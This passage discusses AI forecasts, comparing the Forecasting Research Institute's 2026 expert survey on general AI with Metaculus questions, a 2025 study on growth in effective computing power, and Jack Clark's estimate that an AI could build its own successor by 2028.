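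The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of general AI leaves out robotics and requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert put this at 2050, provided it happens before 2100. That is about 18 years later than the Metaculus date for a system that can build a model car. These experts evidently don't think physical skill is the only hard part, since their forecast is for mainly non-physical work such as law and management.

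This also makes the four-year gap on Metaculus weaker evidence of how far robotics lags. The forecast date can depend more on whether a question requires competence on a few tests or excellence in every occupation than on whether it requires a robot. The institute's definition also doesn't isolate language, because radiologists and architects do mainly non-physical work that still requires looking at images.

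Other forecasts concern the speed of AI research itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study that asked experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) how likely it was that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Effective computing power grows with more chips or better algorithms. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help. Both forecasts could be right, because a system that can do all the research may still have to wait for chips to test its ideas.
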